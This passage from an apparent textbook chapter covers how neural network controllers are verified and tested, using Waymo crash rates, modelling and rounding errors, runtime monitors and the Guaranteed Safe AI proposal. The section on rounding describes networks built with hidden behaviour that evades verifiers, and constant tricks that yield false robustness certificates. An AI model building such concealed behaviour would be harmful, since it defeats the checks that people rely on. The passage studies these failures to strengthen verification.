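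Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take far longer. The same hundred cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which at the death rate of human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

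Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the smaller figure of 275 million. But that figure applies only if no deaths occur, and it is based on the national death rate instead of the rate on the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison.

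Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) is an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The table gives crash involvements per million miles from both sources.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | Source |
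|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | Waymo |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | Waymo |
| Injury, in a crash worth reporting to the police | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower | Teoh and colleagues |
| All crashes worth reporting to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | Teoh and colleagues |

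The two sources' injury rates differ by more than a factor of two for both Waymo and human drivers, yet the relative difference between Waymo and human drivers is almost the same in both. Their methods explain much of the disagreement between the sources. Waymo has to report very minor contacts that human drivers seldom report. The company therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

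The rates for the rarest crashes in the table are the least certain. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. A 95 percent interval around a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate is probably less than a sixth of the human one. Smaller categories leave more uncertainty. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but the data are compatible with anything from a 62 percent lower rate to one almost four times as high. Waymo's larger data set shows a clear difference, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists compared with 65 expected.

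Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate even if the car drives no better. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because the rate of crashes in which an airbag opens is also 82 percent lower, and that rate doesn't depend on passengers in the same way.

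The comparison excludes motorways and covers only a few American cities with little snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new places or other companies. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo publishes detailed enough mileage data.

The software also keeps changing. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, since splitting them would leave too few for each. The published rates are therefore averages over past versions, weighted towards recent ones because the mileage has grown fast. A new version has no record of its own when it is released, and Waymo relies on a separate safety assessment to approve it.

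Crashing less often than human drivers is a weaker requirement than most of those in earlier sections. The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a driverless fleet "safe". But a lower crash rate is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, which no existing proof can establish.

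### What testing can do that a proof cannot

A single failed run disproves a claim that the controller is always safe, and the engineer can replay the run to find the cause. Testing also works for networks of any size, including those that steer using camera images.

When failures are possible but rare, tests can support a much tighter bound on the probability of failure than a poorly chosen certificate does. For the unreliable actuator, the simplest supermartingale showed only that this probability was at most 50 percent. Three thousand runs without a failure would support a bound of 0.1 percent, and with a true rate of 0.01 percent, a series of that length would have no failures about three times out of four. Runs of a few dozen steps are long enough here, because almost all failures happen within the first few steps.

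Testing the physical machine requires no model. The test includes the actual sensors, delays, friction and software errors, even those nobody has thought to describe. A test in simulation lacks this advantage because, like a proof, it depends on a model.

Real runs can also expose requirements that nobody wrote down. In 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and the Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian along the road. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that October. An engineer could prove that a car never drives into a pedestrian it can avoid without specifying what the car must do when someone is already underneath it.

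## When the proof's model differs from the machine

Even with the right requirement, a proof may fail to cover the machine, because it concerns a model and the machine may behave differently.

The proof for the running example assumes a growth factor a of 1.2. The controller u = −0.7x also works for any true factor from 1.2 to 1.7 (shown in the sections on uncertain weights), so the certificate V = x² still holds if the true factor is 40 percent higher than the engineer believes. At a = 1.75, however, the deviation grows by 5 percent per step, and one that starts at 0.6 becomes unsafe on the 15th step, even though the proof for a = 1.2 contains no error.

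The proof relies on other assumptions besides the growth factor. The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others correct. Each failure starts from x = 0.6.

| Assumption | In the proof | Still safe | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | a = 1.2 | a up to 1.7 | a = 1.75: unsafe on step 15 |
| Disturbances | None | Pushes of up to 0.6 per step | Constant push of 0.65: unsafe on step 3 |
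| Sensing | The controller sees the true x | Errors of up to 0.85 | Reading always 0.9 too low: unsafe on step 4 |
| Timing | The action uses the current x | A delay of one step | A delay of two steps: unsafe on step 12 |
| Arithmetic | Exact | Action rounded to multiples of 1.2 | Action rounded to multiples of 1.5: unsafe on step 4 |

A real machine has all these errors at once, and each one reduces the tolerance for the others. Setting a to 1.5 is harmless by itself, but it lowers the largest tolerable push from 0.6 to 0.24. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore calls it "too broad" to claim that a learned certificate makes a neural controller unconditionally stable.

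### Leaving room for disturbances

An engineer can build a tolerance for errors into the proof. Suppose that in the model V falls by at least a fraction κ at every step, and that a disturbance can then raise it by at most η. The next value of V is at most

(1 − κ)V(x) + η

If V(x) is at most ρ and η ≤ κρ, then V at the next step is also at most ρ, so the sublevel set V ≤ ρ is invariant under every permitted disturbance. V can rise where it is below η/κ, so the state approaches the set V ≤ η/κ instead of the target. In the running example with V = |x|, κ is 0.5. Pushes of up to 0.1 can move the state away from zero, but in the long run they cannot keep it more than 0.2 away.

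The engineer can bound η with a Lipschitz constant L for V. If the true next state is always within δ of the predicted one, η is at most Lδ, so the proof holds for any δ up to κρ/L. This limit depends on V as well as on the machine. In the running example, it is 0.6 for V = |x| but only 0.45 for V = x², because x² is steeper near the unsafe states.

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to the kind of certificate that Mandal and colleagues used for docking, in which V falls by a fixed amount ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. The robust version requires V to fall for every next state within δ of the predicted one. An ordinary certificate already meets this condition if δ is below ε/L, so a flatter V, with a smaller L, tolerates larger errors.

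They compared three ways of training for such tolerance. The first trains adversarially, searching near each predicted next state for the point where V is highest. The second adds a penalty unless V falls by an extra Lδ. The third limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, using a search to find the smallest limit at which training still succeeds. A solver then found the largest δ for which it could prove each certificate.

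| Training method | Proved δ, pendulum | Proved δ, docking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Attacks | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |
| Extra decrease of Lδ | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| Limit on the Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |

The paper's headline figure of "4.6 times" is the increase on the pendulum, where the best bound is 5.6 times the standard controller's. On the docking task the increase was 83 percent. The bounds are still small, and the standard controller's bound on the pendulum is so small that a modest modelling error would void the proof.

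Tests with random errors can easily miss this weakness. In simulations with random errors of up to 0.05 in each state variable, every controller succeeded in all runs on both tasks. When an attack instead used errors of at most 0.01 chosen to raise V, the standard pendulum controller succeeded in only 39 percent of runs and the attack-trained one in 89 percent. But training against attacks of one size did not protect against larger ones. On the docking task, under attacks of size 0.05, the attack-trained controller succeeded in 17 percent of runs, half as often as the standard one, while the two Lipschitz methods succeeded in more than 80 percent.

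The certificate still assumes that the controller sees the true state, and Wang and colleagues leave errors in its observations to later work.

Both tasks have few state variables. Harapanahalli and Coogan, in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, handle more than 50 by looking for an invariant polytope instead of a Lyapunov function. They build an auxiliary system whose state describes the positions of the polytope's faces. If the signs of that state's rate of change at a single point show that no face moves outwards, the polytope is invariant under all permitted disturbances. Checking one point takes far less computation than branch and bound over a region in 50 dimensions.

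### An error bound for a learned model

A proof about learned dynamics reaches the machine only through a bound on the difference between the two. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) states that its method does not certify stability for an unknown model, and then gives a way to use partial knowledge. Let the modelling error be zero at the target, and let it change by at most K₁ per unit of state and K₂ per unit of action. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is γ, the error at state x is at most

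(K₁ + K₂γ)‖x‖

The permitted error shrinks as the state approaches the target, so the system can still converge. In the running example, the effect of the action is known, so K₂ is 0, and K₁ is the error in a. V = |x| falls as long as K₁ is below 0.5, which gives the same limit as before, a = 1.7.

Engineers can derive an error bound from tests and known physics. Suppose they compare the learned model with the machine at states 0.1 apart, find errors of at most 0.02, and know from physics that the error changes by at most 2 per unit of x. Every state in the tested range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the error there is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.12. In the proof, they can treat this error as a push of up to 0.12, and the state approaches a band of 0.24 around the target. A Bayesian model gives a credible set instead of a fixed error bound.

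Known physics can also reduce what has to be learned. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes models that keep the known equations and use a network only for the missing terms. It also describes networks whose structure prevents the model from creating energy, whatever its weights. This rules out some absurd predictions where there are no data, but such a model can still have the wrong energy function, so the proof still needs an error bound.

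Engineers can also use an error bound to show that a network is safe when it imitates a safe but slow controller. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the original controller plans ahead with a model and is designed to tolerate errors in its actions up to a set size. A certified bound shows that the network's actions stay within that tolerance, so the planner's guarantees also hold for the network.

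### Controllers that work from images

The link from the state to a camera image is harder to model than the motion of a machine, because the image also depends on the light, the weather and everything else in view, and nobody has equations for all of that. Lin and colleagues avoided modelling the image for the taxiing aircraft by assuming a bound on the error in the position estimate. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera in their braking problem with a generative network, so their result covers only images that network can produce.

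Statistics on typical errors do not give the bound, because errors in successive images tend to occur together. Suppose the controller in the running example reads the state from a camera that fails on 1 percent of images and reports 0 when it fails. The controller then does nothing, and four failures in a row can make the system unsafe. If failures were independent, one in 100 million runs starting from 0.6 would begin with four failures. If they came from fog banks that each last ten images, 0.7 percent of those runs would, even though the camera still fails on 1 percent of images.

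In practice, engineers combine partial evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses sonar to follow pipes in murky water with unknown currents and no satellite navigation. No single proof covers the whole system from sonar image to vehicle motion. Its developers instead verified the networks that interpret the sonar images and some properties of the closed loop, checked the model against simulations, and computed reachable sets during operation to allow for the uncertain surroundings.

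### Between one update and the next

A discrete-time proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts, but the machine also moves between them. If the frictionless mass on a spring passes the centre at a speed of 1.3, it swings out to 1.3, beyond the limit of 1.2. A program that samples its position at that moment and every half cycle afterwards would record zero every time.

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) gives the correction for a set that is invariant in discrete time. The engineer widens the set by the largest possible discretisation error and checks that the widened set contains no unsafe state. If the mass never moves faster than 1.3 and the program samples it every tenth of a second, its position is always within 0.065 of the nearest sample, so the samples must stay below 1.135 instead of 1.2. The paper notes that for large physical objects this error usually vanishes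 as the sampling interval shrinks. It then drops the correction on empirical grounds, so the result is no longer a proof about the continuous machine.

Reachability tools can instead enclose the whole motion. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) first bounds the actions the network can output at an update. It then holds the action constant, as the real machine does, and uses Taylor models to enclose the continuous motion until the next update.

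Coarse time steps can also produce false alarms. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) simulated one car following another. They found 221 crashes in which the follower had braked as hard as it could, although they had proved that braking would keep it safe. The simulator moved the cars in straight jumps, ten per second. The spurious crashes disappeared when the jumps were made smaller.

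### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic but decreases in places when computed in single precision.

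Rounding can disable a controller. Suppose the program for the running example adds 30 million to the action and then subtracts it. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so the proof still applies. But single-precision numbers of that size are 2 apart, so every action smaller than 1 in magnitude becomes zero. The system then becomes unsafe after four steps, just as it would with the controller off.

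Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used the same trick on image classifiers. The certificates guarantee that no small change to an image alters its classification, and they come from a program that has been formally proved correct. Murray added a constant of one million inside a network that recognises handwritten digits and cancelled it in the next layer. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding slightly changed images that the network classified differently. In a similarly altered network for colour photographs, 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent, were false.

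The certificates for the unaltered networks also had counterexamples, but only for changes of less than about two millionths, which are far too small to matter. Murray found none for changes of the usual sizes. Accidental rounding is therefore a minor risk for an ordinary network, but a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish an ordinary network from a manipulated one.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the order or precision of the computer's operations. On parallel hardware, that order can vary from run to run. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect the hidden behaviour. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results.

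One remedy is to bound the rounding error separately and add it to the margin. Murray's certifier does this in milliseconds per image, and it rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. For a controller, the bounded error becomes one more small disturbance. Near a boundary with no margin, a tiny error can reverse the result. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore has the safety filter compute an action quickly, then check it again without relying on the rounded comparisons from the first calculation.

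### What a monitor needs to act in time

An engineer who cannot rule out every error in advance can add a *runtime monitor*, a small program that checks conditions while the machine operates and switches to a fallback when one fails. The monitor can check the network's actions, as a safety filter does, or the proof's assumptions.

In their car study, Prebet and colleagues check actions. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car on a single lane never hits the car in front, however long the trip, if it always chooses a permitted acceleration. An acceleration is permitted if the car could hold it until its next chance to react and then still stop in time, even if the car in front brakes at full force. The proof assumes a maximum reaction time, a minimum braking force for the following car and a maximum braking force for the car in front.

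Suppose, for illustration, that both cars drive at 30 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each is 5 metres long, and the follower reacts at least once a second. The follower may hold its speed if the distance between their front bumpers exceeds 35 metres, but it needs more than 70 metres to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. If it reacted only every two seconds, it would need more than 65 metres even to hold its speed. If the car in front could brake at 9 metres per second squared, each of these distances would rise by 40 metres.

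The monitor replaces any forbidden action with braking. Prebet and colleagues tested it on a network that had learned to drive in a simulator where other cars rarely braked hard. In 1,000 runs behind a car that did brake hard, the network crashed 996 times without the monitor and never with it. The monitor in this test was an ordinary Python program, so the proof covers the rule but not the code that applies it.

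A second network, trained with frequent emergency braking, completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. But a verifier found over 11,000 regions of states where the network's action was forbidden, and simulations from those regions produced 8,713 crashes. The monitor is therefore worth having even for a controller that didn't crash in testing.

How early a monitor must act depends on its delay. In the running example with an actuator limit of 0.2, the fixed controller can recover from any state with |x| below 1. If the network may take the worst possible action once more before the fallback starts, the monitor has to switch while |x| is below 0.667. With two such actions the threshold is 0.389, and with three it is 0.157. With four, no threshold works, because the network could drive the state from zero past 1 before the fallback starts. The check itself is seldom the main source of delay.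 For a simple Lyapunov condition, *Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control* (2025) describes the added delay as negligible next to the 1 to 10 milliseconds that actuators typically take.

The fallback also has to suit the surroundings. A car can brake, but a drone inspecting an underground mine may lose its signal and still have to get out. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that retraces its path and lands. Its developers also had to show that this manoeuvre is safe.

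A monitor that checks assumptions compares the machine's behaviour with the model. If the running example has a = 1.75, the state moves from 0.6 to 0.63 after an action of −0.42. The monitor can calculate a = (0.63 + 0.42)/0.6 = 1.75 after a single step and change w to 1.2, which is safe for every a up to 2.2. It has 14 steps to spare. But if unknown pushes of up to 0.05 are possible, the estimate can be off by 0.08 at x = 0.6 and by 5 at x = 0.01, so the monitor cannot tell a good model from a bad one close to the target.

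A check can also be too strict to be useful. The simulator in the car study differed from the model so often that a full check of the assumptions would have switched off one version of the protection in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether braking would still work from the current state. One difference was that, under the simulator's original settings, the "brake" action could make the car speed up, because it only lowered a target speed, which could still be above the current speed.

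Runtime monitors on the robotic arm for catching space debris detected the faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced. This doesn't show that the monitors would detect faults nobody had anticipated, and no monitor can check a quantity that the machine doesn't measure.

### Keeping part of a certificate after a change

After a monitor or a person notices a change, the engineer can retrain the controller and redo the whole proof, but this may take hours. Sometimes part of the old proof is still valid. If the running example's dynamics change only where |x| is above 0.8, the interval |x| ≤ 0.6 remains invariant, because no trajectory that starts inside it reaches the changed region.

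Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, extend this to systems with random disturbances. Their certificates are functions C that are at most 1 at the start and fall on average until the system reaches its goal. By the supermartingale bound, the probability that C ever climbs to a level c is at most 1/c. If the dynamics change in a known region where C is at least m, the system therefore avoids that region on its way to the goal with a probability of at least

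1 − 1/m

and this is the new guarantee, unless the old one was already lower. It holds whatever happens inside the region, even if the robot gets stuck there for good. If m is below 1, nothing remains of the guarantee.

In one example, a robot crossing a warehouse has a guaranteed 88 percent chance of reaching the next room without hitting a wall. When one of the other rooms becomes unusable, the guarantee falls to 70 percent, because the lowest value of C in that room is about 3.3. No network needs retraining. Over 63 such tasks, training a new certificate from scratch took 15 minutes on average and usually gave a weaker guarantee. Calculating the new guarantee from the old certificate was about a thousand times faster. For a longer trip through several rooms, the original route lost its guarantee completely, but the program found another route with a guarantee of 33 percent.

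The method requires knowing where the dynamics have changed, but not how. It is also cautious, since it treats an unexpected puddle as if it were a pit. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) proposes repairing the certificate locally instead.

### From controllers to general AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed seeking guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. These parts correspond to the dynamics, the safety requirement and the solver in earlier sections. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give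 enough assurance for very capable systems, for much the same reason that runs without a failure cannot rule out rare failures.

Open settings have no counterpart to the equation x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). An AI assistant that sends emails affects the world through the people who read them, and nobody can write an equation for how those people will react. "Do no harm", like "do not startle patients", has no formal statement. A proof would therefore show only that the assistant meets a substitute requirement in a model of unknown accuracy, and every assumption in the table at the start of this section could fail by an unknown amount.

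Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can be incomplete and uncertain. It can allow for many possible worlds, including some to which nobody can assign a probability, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. The specification can cover particular dangers instead of everything people value, and AI systems could help write the model and the specification.

This answer can fail, because a model broad enough to include the real machine may be too broad for any fixed controller to be proved safe. In the running example, if the engineer knows only that a lies between 0 and 3, no fixed w is safe for all of these values, because they span more than 2. A controller that learns as it runs can do better. With w = 1.5, the first step takes the state no further than 0.9, and if there are no disturbances, the controller can work out a from that one step. But this works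 only if a mistake in the first step is harmless and a single unknown number describes everything that could go wrong.

The proposal looks more practical for bounded systems with good models. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to use them on systems such as power grids, where engineers already have equations and written limits.

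AI is also making the proofs easier to produce. Murray developed the computer-checked theory behind the rounding certifier with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. Murray checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems by hand, because a proof checker cannot verify that these describe the intended system.
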